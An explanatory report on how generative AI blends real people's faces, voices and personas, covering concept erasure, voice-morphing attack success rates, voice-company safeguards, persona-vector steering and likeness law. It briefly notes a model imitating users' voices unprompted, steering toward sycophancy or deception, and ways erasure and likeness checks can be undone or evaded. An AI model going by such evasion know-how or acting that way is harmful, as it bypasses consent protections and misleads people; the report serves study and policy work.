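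If real models behave like this, erasure would protect A quite well, and viewers might recognise B in the result or nobody at all. The protection would be weaker if A shared a striking feature with the people the model is meant to keep, because CARE is designed to leave shared features in place. To test this, researchers would have to compare blends from the same model before and after erasure, and ask people who know both actors whom they see.

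### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A company that hosts its own model can use any of these methods. CARE and EraseSAE act during image generation and leave the generator's weights unchanged. NLCE also acts during generation and needs no retraining, but it edits some of the weights. Preparation can be quick, with CARE's extra calculation taking 1.2 seconds and TEA's training about five. A company could realistically add people as they opt out if it solved the problem of long lists.

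An edit that runs alongside the model also suits a consent scheme, because the company could switch the edit off for a customer with a licence, whereas an edit to shared weights applies to everyone, including the actor.

Erasing a person from the model would mainly help a hosted service by leaving fewer likenesses for the output check to catch, so users would see fewer refusals. The company would still need the check, because editing the text encoder doesn't affect faces supplied in reference photographs, and users could still enter descriptions that the edit didn't cover.

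It is also uncertain how well the results apply to current products. The still-image celebrity tests of TEA, CARE and NLCE all used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Farashah and colleagues tested TEA on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 too, but only for nudity and artists' styles. It is unclear whether commercial developers erase celebrities from their models at all.

Anyone who downloads a model can turn off an edit that runs alongside the weights, just as users of the first Stable Diffusion could turn off its safety filter. Only a change to the weights is included in every later copy of the model, and it does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. Erased concepts have often been recovered, even from models that had stopped producing them in response to ordinary prompts, as both Xiang and colleagues and Farashah and colleagues acknowledge in their papers on defences. Farashah and colleagues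 also limit their claims to attackers who do not change the weights, which anyone who has downloaded a model can do.

Erasing a person from a model before release can still change what most people get. Someone who types an actor's name into the published model would usually see a stranger, and an application built on it would not produce the actor by default. Erasure also matters more for blends made with a published model than for those made on a hosted service, because a user who mixes embeddings on their own computer usually faces no other restriction. How much it hinders that user depends on their skill and persistence.

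## Voices and written personas

The findings on faces apply fairly well to voices, because speaker-recognition software represents voices as points in a space, much as face-recognition software does with faces, and human listeners seem to do something similar. The findings apply less well to writing, where a single fact can identify someone regardless of the style.

### Voices as points in a space

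Speaker-recognition software computes a speaker embedding from a voice recording, much as face-recognition software computes an embedding from a photograph. In *Voice Morphing*, Pani, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) used two popular recognisers, ECAPA-TDNN, whose embeddings have 192 numbers, and x-vector, whose embeddings have 512. Both compare speakers by cosine similarity. Many voice generators also take a speaker embedding as input, along with the text to read aloud.

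Different speaker recognisers score similarity on different scales. When the threshold was set so that one in 1,000 pairs of different speakers would match, it was 0.46 for ECAPA-TDNN and 0.96 for x-vector. An even blend of two unrelated embeddings scores 0.71 with each source, so it would pass the ECAPA-TDNN threshold but fail the x-vector one. An even blend would reach 0.96 only if the two speakers had a similarity of about 0.84 to begin with.

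Human listeners seem to code a voice by how it differs from an average voice, as in the norm-based version of face space. *A unified coding strategy for processing faces and voices* (Yovel and Belin, 2013) reviews experiments with "anti-voices", the counterparts of anti-faces. After hearing an anti-voice, listeners tend to hear the opposite speaker in the average voice, which normally sounds like nobody in particular. Activity in voice-sensitive parts of the brain also varies with a voice's acoustic distance from the average. Distinctive voices are easier to recognise and averaged ones sound more attractive, so a blend of many speakers should sound pleasant and anonymous. Ross and Palmeri's objection probably applies here too, since a model that stores only individual examples might reproduce the same aftereffects.

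Experimenters make voice morphs in known proportions with software that separates a recording into components such as pitch, duration and vocal tract resonances. They mark corresponding points in two speakers' vowels and interpolate each component between them, as *Perceptual Auditory Aftereffects on Voice Identity Using Brief Vowel Stimuli* explains. Listeners tend to divide a sequence of such morphs sharply into two identities, according to *No clear evidence of a difference between individuals who self-report an absence*. An even blend of two familiar voices may therefore seem to belong to one of the speakers, as with faces.

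Voice recognition can also fail for reasons unrelated to blending. *Flexible voices* cites an experiment in which listeners did little better than chance at recognising people they knew who spoke in falsetto, even with 15 seconds of speech. In *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers*, by contrast, listeners coped well with impersonators and singers, and familiarity helped them recognise one person across very different recordings. But listeners who can tell an impersonator from the original may still hear the likeness, since an impersonator's audience usually knows both that the voice is fake and whose voice it is meant to be.

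### Blending two speakers

Pani and colleagues appear to have been the first to make synthetic speech that matched two people at once. They averaged two speakers' embeddings and fed the result to a speech generator they had retrained on about half an hour of speech from each person. Retraining took 8 to 10 hours per pair, so they tested only 43 pairs, chosen because the speakers' voices already scored as similar on ECAPA-TDNN.

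*VoxMorph* (Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) removed most of these limits. Its method needs as little as five seconds of speech from each person and no retraining. It computes one embedding for speaking style, such as rhythm and pitch, and another for the underlying sound of the voice, then blends the two people's embeddings of each type separately. Krishnamurthy and Rattani tested it on 500 random same-sex pairs of speakers. A version of the older method did much worse on their pairs than it had on the similar-sounding voices.

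The table shows how often a blend matched both speakers at three settings, described by how many pairs of strangers would wrongly match.

| Method and recogniser | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pani and colleagues, ECAPA-TDNN | 91.2% | 62.1% | 21.6% |
| Pani and colleagues, x-vector | 82.1% | 39.0% | 4.3% |
| The older method, rerun by Krishnamurthy and Rattani | 52.1% | 5.6% | 0% |
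| VoxMorph, one short clip per speaker | 99.8% | 96.0% | 60.6% |
| VoxMorph, up to seven clips | 100% | 97.2% | 67.8% |

VoxMorph's rates are higher than most rates for blended faces, but they come from a single recogniser, Resemblyzer. Resemblyzer uses the same type of network as VoxMorph's encoder for speaking style, which may have raised the rates. When Krishnamurthy and Rattani replaced that encoder with each of three others, the single-clip rate at the strictest setting fell from 60.6% to about 48%. Pani and colleagues also found that success on one recogniser didn't guarantee success on another. By a separate measure, 60.4% of their blends succeeded on at least one of two recognisers at the middle setting, but only 7.6% succeeded on both.

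The averaging method also mattered. At the strictest setting, voices blended with VoxMorph's spherical interpolation matched both speakers 67.8% of the time, compared with 34.8% for plain averaging. Plain averaging causes shrinkage, which may make the voice more generic, but a second linear method reached 62.6%, so shrinkage may not fully explain the gap.

Repeated attempts greatly increased the chance of matching both speakers in a pair. Pani and colleagues generated 100 samples per pair. At the strictest setting on ECAPA-TDNN, 21.6% of the samples matched both speakers, but 81.4% of the pairs had at least one sample that did.

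Both studies used audiobook readers and measured success with software, so they don't show whether a fan would recognise a famous actor in a blend.

### What voice companies check

The tightest restriction is to offer only preset voices. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes this approach for ChatGPT's voice mode, which used voices OpenAI had created with actors. A classifier compared the speech with the chosen preset during generation and blocked it if the speaker no longer matched. OpenAI added this check because, in testing, the model had occasionally started imitating the user's voice without being asked. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its detections in English were correct.

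This check avoids the main difficulty of comparing outputs with protected people because it compares the speech with one approved voice instead of thousands of forbidden ones. It should therefore block an imitation of anyone, whether the user named, described or blended them. Nobody has to enrol for protection, but users can't invent a voice.

OpenAI now lets any customer of its programming interface create a voice from a written description of qualities such as accent, age, pitch, texture and pace. Customers must not ask for an imitation of a named person, public figure or fictional character, but they don't need a consent recording. The documentation warns that voices may not be unique and doesn't mention comparing them with the voices of famous people.

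A description will probably rarely reproduce a particular person's voice. *Familiarity and Voice Representation* reports that no study had found a universal set of acoustic features that reliably identifies a speaker, so a list of qualities is likely to fit many people. Sony AI found a similar result for celebrities' faces, but there seems to be no published rate for voices. A very unusual voice may be easier to describe, as Wonder Woman's costume was.

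OpenAI's rules are stricter for a voice copied from a recording. Only approved customers can make one, and they must supply a recording of the speaker reading a set consent phrase, plus a voice sample from the same speaker. Microsoft also requires a spoken statement in which speakers name themselves and the company that will use the voice. These procedures suit a voice from one speaker, but a blend would need consent from each contributor, and OpenAI's procedure provides for only one.

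ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company, blocks particular voices. It says in *What are No-Go Voices?* that the safeguard restricts clones that "approximate the voices of prominent public figures", which suggests that it compares sounds instead of names. The safeguard covers hundreds of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities, according to *An update on our preparation for elections*. Krishnamurthy and Rattani's results suggest that such a comparison could catch many equal blends of two voices. With several clips per speaker, 99.8% of their blends matched at least one of the two people at the strictest setting. But ElevenLabs publishes no threshold or error rate with these descriptions, and it acknowledges in *Safety* that its safeguards sometimes miss misuse or block legitimate users.

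Some of the voices such a system would need to protect can also be licensed. TechRadar's *Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey have licensed their voices to AI* reports that Caine's voice became available through two ElevenLabs products in March 2026. A detector would therefore need a record of permissions, as it would for licensed faces.

### The Sky dispute

In May 2024, the actor Scarlett Johansson objected to Sky, one of ChatGPT's preset voices. No user had typed Johansson's name, and OpenAI said that nobody had tried to imitate her.

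OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives the company's account of the casting. OpenAI put out a call for actors in May 2023, chose five voices from more than 400 submissions, and recorded them in June and July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, approached Johansson on September 11 about becoming a sixth voice. She declined a week later, and the five voices launched on September 25. Altman contacted her team again on May 10, 2024, three days before OpenAI introduced GPT-4o.

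Fortune (2024) reported that Johansson said the voice in the demonstration was "eerily similar" to hers, and that close friends and news outlets couldn't tell the difference. She hired lawyers, who wrote to OpenAI asking how it had created the voice. OpenAI paused Sky on May 19. It said Sky's voice belonged to a different professional actress using her natural speaking voice, and that AI voices should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice.

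TechRadar's *The ChatGPT ‘Sky’ assistant wasn't a deliberate copy of Scarlett Johansson’s voice* reported on a Washington Post investigation, based partly on documents that OpenAI had shared. The investigation suggested, in line with OpenAI's account, that the company had hired Sky's voice actress months before Altman contacted Johansson. This is fairly good evidence against the simplest accusation, that OpenAI hired an imitator after Johansson refused. It doesn't settle whether the casting team had Johansson's voice in mind earlier, or whether the public would hear her in Sky.

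On the second question, Johansson's statement is evidence that some people who knew her voice well heard a likeness. But nobody seems to have played Sky to a large group of listeners and asked who it was without mentioning Johansson. Once the dispute was in the news, listeners already had her name in mind, like viewers who read a caption before looking at a blended face.

A restriction keyed to names would not have applied to OpenAI's Sky voice. A sensitive enough check against Johansson's recordings might have flagged it, but would have blocked an actress from licensing her own natural voice because a more famous person sounded similar. Software could measure the resemblance, but it couldn't settle which woman's interest should come first. Courts have ruled on deliberate soundalikes, but OpenAI said in its defence that the resemblance wasn't deliberate.

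### Style, claims and borrowed traits

A user can ask a chatbot to write in a novelist's style, to pose as the novelist, or to play an invented detective with the novelist's wit. Text in the novelist's style may resemble their work without being presented as theirs. When the chatbot poses as the novelist, a signature can mislead readers even if the prose is nothing like the novelist's. The detective's wit is a trait that the novelist shares with many other people.

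OpenAI's rule against using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse authenticity applies most clearly to false claims about the source. A message that purports to come from a real politician could break it, however poor the imitation. An openly labelled pastiche probably wouldn't, since nobody should mistake its origin. The detective raises no question of authenticity unless readers take the character for the novelist. The rule therefore depends more on what readers will believe about the source than on the quality of the imitation.

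Restrictions triggered by names also work differently in text, because a false claim to be someone usually includes the person's name, which a filter can detect. But a filter that blocked every such name would also block biographies, news summaries and satire. It would still miss a deception in which the name appears only on the account that posts the text.

### Adding and subtracting personality

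Language models have something like a space of personality traits. In a 2025 paper called *Persona Vectors*, researchers including members of Anthropic showed how to find a direction inside a model for a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, describe the method, which they reused:

1. A language model receives a description of the trait. It writes five pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, along with 40 questions and a scoring guide.
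2. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction. The other half are for testing.
3. The researchers record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while answering, and average them for each kind of answer.
4. They subtract one average from the other.

The result is the persona vector v. To steer the model, they add a multiple of it to the activations h at one layer:

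h_new = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. The dataset covers evil, sycophancy and hallucination, according to *Steer Like the LLM* (2026). These are general tendencies rather than representations of particular people. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) notes that the vectors can also be used to detect changes in a model's character after further training.

Feng and colleagues extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" personality dimensions. Adding the "outgoing" and "compassionate" vectors raised the model's scores for both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Some traits were harder to raise. With α at 2, "outgoing" rose from 45.4 to 97.7 on a 100-point scale, but "self-interested" rose only from 7.7 to 20.8, probably because safety training had discouraged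 that trait. Another language model assigned the scores.

Other work suggests that adding trait directions does not always combine the traits. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that addition can express two traits if their directions are compatible, but that no weighting expresses both if the directions oppose each other. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that a search for five separate behavioural traits found mostly one shared direction, for how much initiative the model takes.

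Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, tested addition more directly. They used more than 2,100 fictional characters scored on eight personality functions derived from Carl Jung's theory. For each of twelve pairs of functions, they found a direction for the combination by comparing characters who scored high on both with characters who scored low. Then they checked how well a weighted sum of the two separate directions reproduced the combined direction.

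Zai and colleagues measured how much of the combination the sum failed to reconstruct, where 0 would mean a perfect reconstruction and 1 none. This remainder averaged 0.38 and 0.35 on two of the three models, compared with 0.77 for directions from unrelated pairs. The sum captured much of the combination but missed something specific to it. Zai and colleagues acknowledge that Jung's scheme has weak support in psychology. Their scores also came from questionnaires that the models answered themselves. The characters served only as examples of traits, so the experiment doesn't show what a blend of Jay Gatsby and Aladdin would be like.

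Pai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BILLY*, came closer to blending whole personas by averaging vectors for roles such as "creative professional" and "environmentalist". On a test of unusual uses for everyday objects, one model scored 4.71 out of 5 for originality with the averaged vectors, compared with 4.07 when a prompt asked it to adopt several roles. The roles described types of people rather than individuals, and the test did not measure whether anyone could be recognised in the answers.

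### When the persona is a real person

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested named people, but only one at a time. They applied the persona-vector method to 50 targets, including Alan Turing, Marie Curie, Albert Einstein and Stephen Hawking, using the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. They compared steering with telling the model whom or what to be, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer out of 100 for how well it fitted the target.

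| Target | Steering | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of people, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Named public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering worked about as well as prompting for general traits, but much worse for named people. Bas and Novak think this is because imitating Curie requires facts about her life and work, which a single direction seems to supply poorly. Across the whole test, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Bas and Novak used only one layer and a few contrasting prompts per target, so a better method might narrow the gap.

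For now, at least on this model, using a real person's name is a more effective way to imitate them in text than steering. Ordinary users can also do it, whereas steering requires access to the model's activations. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in a prompt override steering, so the prompt may dominate even for someone who has that access.

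The scores don't show whether readers would recognise the person, because the judge had a separate scoring guide for each target and so didn't have to identify the person itself. Face and speaker recognition have standard similarity scores and measured rates of false matches. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, can compare a text with samples by known authors, but developers have no agreed threshold at which a chatbot's answer counts as a particular person's style. A short answer may also contain too little text to judge.

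Facts cause a further problem because they don't average as faces do. A character born around 1890, halfway between Curie (1867) and Turing (1912), doesn't resemble either. But a character who discovered radium and later worked on breaking the Enigma cipher points clearly to both, even if the prose sounds like neither, because each fact stays intact. The composite argument might therefore hold for a blend of two people's temperaments but not for one that includes their biographies.

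When a synthetic voice delivers a famous line, a voice check could also correctly find no match with the actor who made the line famous, even though most listeners would know at once who was meant.

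## Whether a blend is anyone's likeness in law, contract and ethics

Listeners can identify an actor from a famous line spoken in someone else's voice, and US courts have allowed lawsuits on much the same basis. There are three main ways to show that an advertiser has used a person: it used their name, used a picture or recording in which people recognise them, or evoked their identity by other means. No court seems to have ruled on a generated blend of two people, so any answer has to draw on older cases about imitators and lookalikes and newer rules about digital replicas.

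The older cases mostly rest on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. In the United States this is a matter of state law, and Rosenberg notes in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that most but not all states have some version of it.

### An imitator, a robot and a lookalike

In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler for a car commercial. Her manager refused, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers to copy her recording of a song as closely as possible. The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial didn't use Midler's name or picture. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court held that California's publicity statute didn't help her, because it covered only a person's own voice, and the voice in the commercial was the backing singer's. But the court allowed a claim under common law,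 which judges develop through their decisions, because the agency had deliberately imitated the distinctive, widely known voice of a professional singer to sell a product.

Suppose an advertiser blends Midler's voice with another famous singer's. If listeners recognise only Midler, her claim looks much like the original one. If they recognise both singers, each could probably sue, since nothing in the court's reasoning limits imitation to one person. If they recognise neither, both claims would probably fail because the advertiser has not imitated anyone, even if it intended to. Intention would be easy to prove if the advertiser had typed both names, and much harder if it had described a voice and got Midler's by accident. Deliberate imitation is the element OpenAI denied in the dispute over its Sky voice.

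*White v. Samsung* (1992) went further. Samsung's advertisement showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside the game board from *Wheel of Fortune*, the television show on which Vanna White turned the letters. The same appeals court held that the robot wasn't White's likeness under the statute, but that Samsung might still have appropriated her identity under common law. The judges reasoned that a wig, a gown or a game board alone would point to nobody in particular, but that together they left little doubt about who was meant. This reasoning resembles the pattern argument, which also treats a person as a combination of features.

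Under *White*, how much each person contributes to a blended face may not matter much. A blend of two other actresses, dressed like White and standing at that game board, could evoke White even though her face was not used. If viewers also recognised the two actresses, all three women might have a claim. A blend whose face resembled neither source could still evoke one of them through a costume or a film set.

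Judge Alex Kozinski, who wanted the court to rehear the case, objected that the court had made it unlawful for advertisers even to remind the public of a celebrity. His objection is stronger for generated faces than for one robot, because a generator can produce thousands of good-looking faces, many of which will remind somebody of a celebrity.

The lookalike case *Allen v. National Video* (1985) set out a more demanding test. A chain of video shops advertised with a photograph of Phil Boroff, a professional Woody Allen lookalike, at a shop counter with some of Allen's films. New York's privacy statute protected a person's "portrait or picture". Judge Constance Baker Motley reasoned that the advertisement could violate the statute only if most people who could identify a real photograph of Allen would take this one for a photograph of him. Reminding people of Allen was not enough. Motley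 did not decide whether the photograph met this test. She ruled for Allen under federal law on false endorsement, because customers were likely to think he had approved the advertisement.

The privacy test is unusually close to something an experiment could measure. A blend is an actor's picture if most people who know the actor's face take it for a photograph of that actor. An even blend might fall just short, since 49% of viewers accepted one in the campus test by Kramer and colleagues, though those viewers had the person standing in front of them. A blend could in theory pass the test for both actors, because the two may have largely different audiences, but someone who knows both can hardly take a single face to be both people. A blend that people recognise as neither actor would fail the test.

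False endorsement depends more on context. Even a fairly weak resemblance to an actor could mislead customers about the actor's approval if the ad also showed the actor's films. A clear label could prevent the confusion, and Motley allowed Boroff to keep working as a lookalike wherever the context made it plain that Allen wasn't involved.

### A face-swapping app

*Reface/Off?* (2023), by two lawyers at Perkins Coie, describes the nearest case involving AI, *Young v. NeoCortext*. Kyland Young, a reality television contestant, sued under California law over Reface, an app that let users put their own faces into photographs and videos of celebrities. Young had to show that NeoCortext knowingly used his identity, that it took his name or likeness for its own advantage, that the use had a direct commercial purpose, that he hadn't consented and that he suffered an injury.

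NeoCortext relied partly on a defence for transformative works, which use a celebrity's likeness only as raw material for something new. In 2023 the court refused to dismiss the case on that ground, because changing one face in a photograph was not clearly transformative enough. It also refused to assume that "knowingly" covers only what a company knew and not what it should have known. These rulings let the case continue but didn't establish that the company had broken the law.

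The argument for transformation is stronger for an even blend than for a swap, since an even blend may leave no feature of either person unchanged. It is weaker for a blend weighted heavily towards one person. Young could also point out that the company had collected clips of him and indexed them for users to find. Someone suing the maker of a general-purpose generator would usually find it harder to link their name to the finished picture.

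### Three rules for digital replicas

Newer rules reach beyond advertising. According to Byte Back (2026), eight US states have laws that specifically address AI-generated replicas of a voice or likeness. One of them, Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, took effect in July 2024. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right, and Denmark plans to protect everyone's appearance and voice through its copyright law.

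The table compares the ELVIS Act, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* as it left committee in June, and the draft that Denmark sent to the European Commission. The Danish wording follows *A new sense of self*, an account by the intellectual-property firm Dennemeyer.

| | NO FAKES Act | ELVIS Act | Danish draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of recognisability | "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual" | For voices, "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual" | A realistic imitation of someone's physical characteristics, such as appearance or voice |
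| Main prohibition | Making an unauthorised replica public | Commercial use, or making a voice or likeness public without permission | Making an imitation public without consent |
| Tools | Covers those designed or marketed for replicas of particular people | Covers those whose main purpose is unauthorised imitation | No separate rule in the clause on imitations |
| Satire and parody | Exempt, unless sexually explicit | Exempt as far as the US Constitution protects free speech | Exempt, unless it is seriously harmful misinformation |
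| Status | Proposed | In force | Proposed |

None of these tests depends on what the user typed. Under the NO FAKES Act, a highly realistic blend that people readily identify as either of two actors would seem to be a replica of each, and anyone publishing it would need permission from both. The Tennessee wording is less clear, because listeners might agree that a voice belongs to one of two singers but disagree about which, and a court could then find that they hadn't attributed it to a particular individual. A blend recognisable as neither source should fall outside both definitions.

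The Danish draft bill may not cover an invented face that has one actor's exact eyes. The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) describes the bill as covering lifelike representations of a person, including their voice and overall appearance, which suggests that the whole impression matters. A lawyer could perhaps still argue that the eyes alone are covered, because the bill protects characteristics.

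The rules also differ for the dead. The Danish protection would last 50 years after a person's death, so it would already have ended for Marilyn Monroe, who died in 1962. Under the NO FAKES Act, the right lasts ten years after death, but heirs who keep using the likeness publicly can renew it for up to 70 years after the death. Someone publishing a blend of Monroe and a living actress might therefore need only the actress's permission in Denmark, but a second permission for Monroe's likeness in the United States.

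The NO FAKES Act would create little liability for companies that offer general-purpose generators. They would be liable for a tool only if it was mainly designed for, or had little commercial use other than, producing unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, or if they promoted it for that purpose. An app advertised for blending two named film stars could meet this test, but an image generator would not meet it just because it could make the same blends. The person who publishes a picture would thus face a rule about the result, while the company behind the tool would face something closer to a rule about names. A user who makes a blend and never shares it would not be liable.

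### Accidents and the progress of the bills

A generator can produce a real person's face by chance, so the Senate committee added a limit on liability for purely coincidental resemblance. The limit applies only if the real person has no public recognition or their likeness has no commercial value. It would protect someone whose invented character looked like an unknown office worker, but usually not someone whose character looked like a film star. The second person would have to rely on other parts of the bill. Ordinary publishers are liable only if they know that the picture is an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoid finding out, and they escape liability if they remove it promptly once they know.

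Under the bill, a publisher couldn't defend itself by showing that it had disclosed the use of AI or the lack of permission, and a disclaimer of resemblance wouldn't count as evidence that the resemblance was coincidental. This is stricter than *Allen*, where a clear context could solve the problem, probably because the bill is meant to give people control over their likeness as well as to protect audiences from confusion.

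*The NO FAKES Act Needs Changes to Protect Video Games* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, called the definition of a replica too broad and noted that games rely heavily on digital versions of actors and athletes. The committee's text, reported two weeks later, no longer counts characters that players generate or customise in a game as user-uploaded material. This matters for blends because many games let players design a face with sliders, and a patient player can recreate a recognisable celebrity without typing a name.

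The current NO FAKES Act is the bill's fourth appearance in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). But Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on September 30. If it passed, it would preserve claims over digital replicas under state laws that existed on January 2, 2025, which should include the ELVIS Act.

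Denmark is also behind schedule. The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025) gave a starting date of March 31, 2026. The European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) reports that a later version moved the date to July 1 and that the Commission sent comments on the draft in February. The government introduced its bill on October 8, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026), and parliament still had to approve it. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

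### Synthetic performers and Tilly Norwood

SAG-AFTRA's 2023 agreement with the film and television studios deals more directly with mixed faces than any of these laws. It distinguishes a digital replica, which audiences can recognise as a real performer, from a synthetic performer, which looks like a real actor but isn't recognisable as any particular one. A studio that makes a replica without the actor's participation generally needs the actor's consent and has to agree on payment. To use a synthetic performer in a human role, a studio has to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

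A further term covers a synthetic performer who has one recognisable part of a real actor's face. The studio needs the actor's consent if two conditions are both true:

1. A main facial feature, meaning the eyes, nose, mouth or ears, is recognisable as that actor's.
2. The studio used the actor's name and that feature in its request to the AI system.

Suppose a studio asks for a character with actor A's eyes and actor B's mouth. Under this term, if the eyes are recognisable but the mouth isn't, the studio needs consent only from A. If it gets the same eyes from a description that names nobody, the term doesn't require A's consent. An average of the two faces, in which no single feature matches either actor, also falls outside the term. If audiences recognise A in the face as a whole, the rules for replicas should apply instead.

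This rule makes it fairly clear what studios may do, but they could avoid it by leaving out the name. It probably works better in a contract than it would as a general law, because studios, unlike anonymous users, have a continuing relationship with the union and may have to explain how they created a character.

The best-known synthetic performer is Tilly Norwood, a photorealistic young woman created by Particle6, the company of actor and producer Eline Van der Velden. In September 2025, Van der Velden said that talent agents were interested in representing the character. SAG-AFTRA responded that Norwood wasn't an actor but a computer-generated character, trained on the work of countless performers without permission or pay. The union also reminded studios that they must give notice and bargain when they use synthetic performers.

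Those objections don't depend on whether Norwood resembles anyone. But a Scottish actress, Briony Monroe, said she recognised her own face and mannerisms in the character, and the British actors' union Equity supported her. Particle6 denied her claim and said it had designed Norwood from scratch.

Even if Monroe were right about the resemblance, the union's facial-feature term would help her only if a studio covered by the agreement had used her name in its request. Under the NO FAKES Act, she would have to show that people could readily identify Norwood as her. Even then, the limit for coincidence could defeat her claim if the resemblance was accidental and a court decided she wasn't well known. An established star would have a much easier case, although a little-known actress may have more to lose if a synthetic double takes the kinds of roles she plays.

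ITIF notes that SAG-AFTRA also updated its terms for digital replicas in video games in 2025, with specific rules on pay. The 2023 film and television agreement ran until June 30, 2026, so later productions depend on the terms that replaced it. Before the talks on a new agreement, the union's leaders discussed charging studios a fee for synthetic performers, which became known as the "Tilly tax". This fee would avoid having to decide whose features a synthetic face contains, but it would pay performers as a group and wouldn't give an actor in Monroe's position any control over the face.

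### Simulating a presence and referring to an appearance

Contracts and statutes don't settle what people owe one another. Kirkpatrick argues that a deepfake can wrong someone who never learns of it. The argument depends on a distinction between simulating a person and depicting them. On this view, people have no authority to stop others from interpreting or referring to their public appearance, but they do have authority to stop others from simulating their presence.

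Kirkpatrick uses four cases to show when people don't need permission to use someone's likeness. A customer shows a hairdresser a photograph of a stranger to get the same haircut, a hobbyist paints a celebrity from a photograph, an animator draws a crude caricature of a politician, and someone uses a yearbook picture to stimulate a private fantasy. The customer only refers to a hairstyle, the painter and the animator produce their own interpretation of someone, and the fantasy stays in one person's mind. A deepfake instead processes a person's face or voice to make a performance that the person never gave.

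On this view, labelling the deepfake doesn't remove the wrong. Kirkpatrick compares the deepfake to a cheque that a creditor forges for exactly the amount he is owed. The creditor has still usurped the debtor's authority to make the payment, and admitting to the forgery would not make it permissible.

If a blend is recognisable as one actor, the argument applies almost unchanged. The generator has produced a performance that people will attribute to that actor, and mixing in a little of someone else's face doesn't excuse it. A blend that viewers recognise as both actors is harder to judge, because it isn't clear whose presence it simulates. Most viewers of a picture of two film stars' imaginary child would understand that neither star is there, so the picture seems closer to a reference than to a forged performance. If the same face recommended a product in an advertisement, viewers might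 think both stars endorsed it.

A blend that resembles neither actor seems closest to the haircut example. The user has borrowed from two people's appearance without making either seem to do anything. Kirkpatrick also objects to the generator processing both faces as raw material. But a generator trained on millions of photographs draws on many people's faces whenever it produces an unfamiliar face, and it is hard to believe that each such picture wrongs all of them. So whether a particular blend wrongs someone probably depends on whether that person seems to be present in it. People may still object separately to how a company collected their photographs or to a user uploading a private one.

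The distinction also depends heavily on the tool. A skilled painter and a generator could produce nearly identical portraits from the same photograph, but Kirkpatrick would treat them differently because the painter's labour and perception come between the subject and the picture. Many people who use generators would reply that they make choices too, especially when they try dozens of blends to find the face they want. That reply is stronger for an invented character than for a realistic video of an actual person speaking.

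Satire is a harder case for Kirkpatrick than the crude cartoon suggests. A satirist might blend two rival politicians into one face to suggest that their policies are the same. The joke works only if viewers recognise both, so a rule against recognisable blends would forbid it. If the picture is photorealistic, it seems to be a simulation under Kirkpatrick's argument, and therefore wrong in at least one respect. The NO FAKES Act, the ELVIS Act and the Danish draft would generally permit it. Politiken's *Kulturminister vil forbyde deling af deepfakes* (2026) reports that Stampe wants to leave room for satire.

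The law seems closer to the right answer here, since politicians have a weaker claim than private people to control how critics portray them. In *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), California's Supreme Court protected a comic that turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human, half-worm villains. Readers could tell whom the artists had in mind, but the court found that the comic had transformed the brothers into something new. A photorealistic blend of two human faces has a weaker claim to that defence, because it can pass for an ordinary photograph.

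Unintended lookalikes fare better under Kirkpatrick's view than under most rules that judge the result. An actress who licenses her own face to a generator has authorised the use, even if she resembles a more famous woman. But if the public readily identified her digital double as the star, it could also need the star's permission under the NO FAKES Act. Once the star had complained, the actress's licence, a truthful label and the fact that the resemblance was unintended might not protect the publisher. Motley's solution for Boroff seems fairer, because it stops lookalikes from misleading customers but lets them use their own faces.

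### One blend, opposite answers

If a user asks for a blend of actors A and B, a rule about names would require permission from both, while a rule about the result would require it from anyone viewers recognise in the picture. The union's 2023 terms combine the two. The table shows whose permission each of the three would require if the user wanted to publish the picture or, for the union's terms, if a studio wanted to use it in a film.

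| Request and result | Rule about names | Rule about the result | 2023 union terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names A and B; looks like neither | A and B | Nobody | Nobody, but the union needs notice |
| Names A and B; looks like A | A and B | A | A |
| Asks by name for A's eyes and B's mouth; only A's eyes are recognisable | A and B | A, if the eyes are enough to identify A | A |
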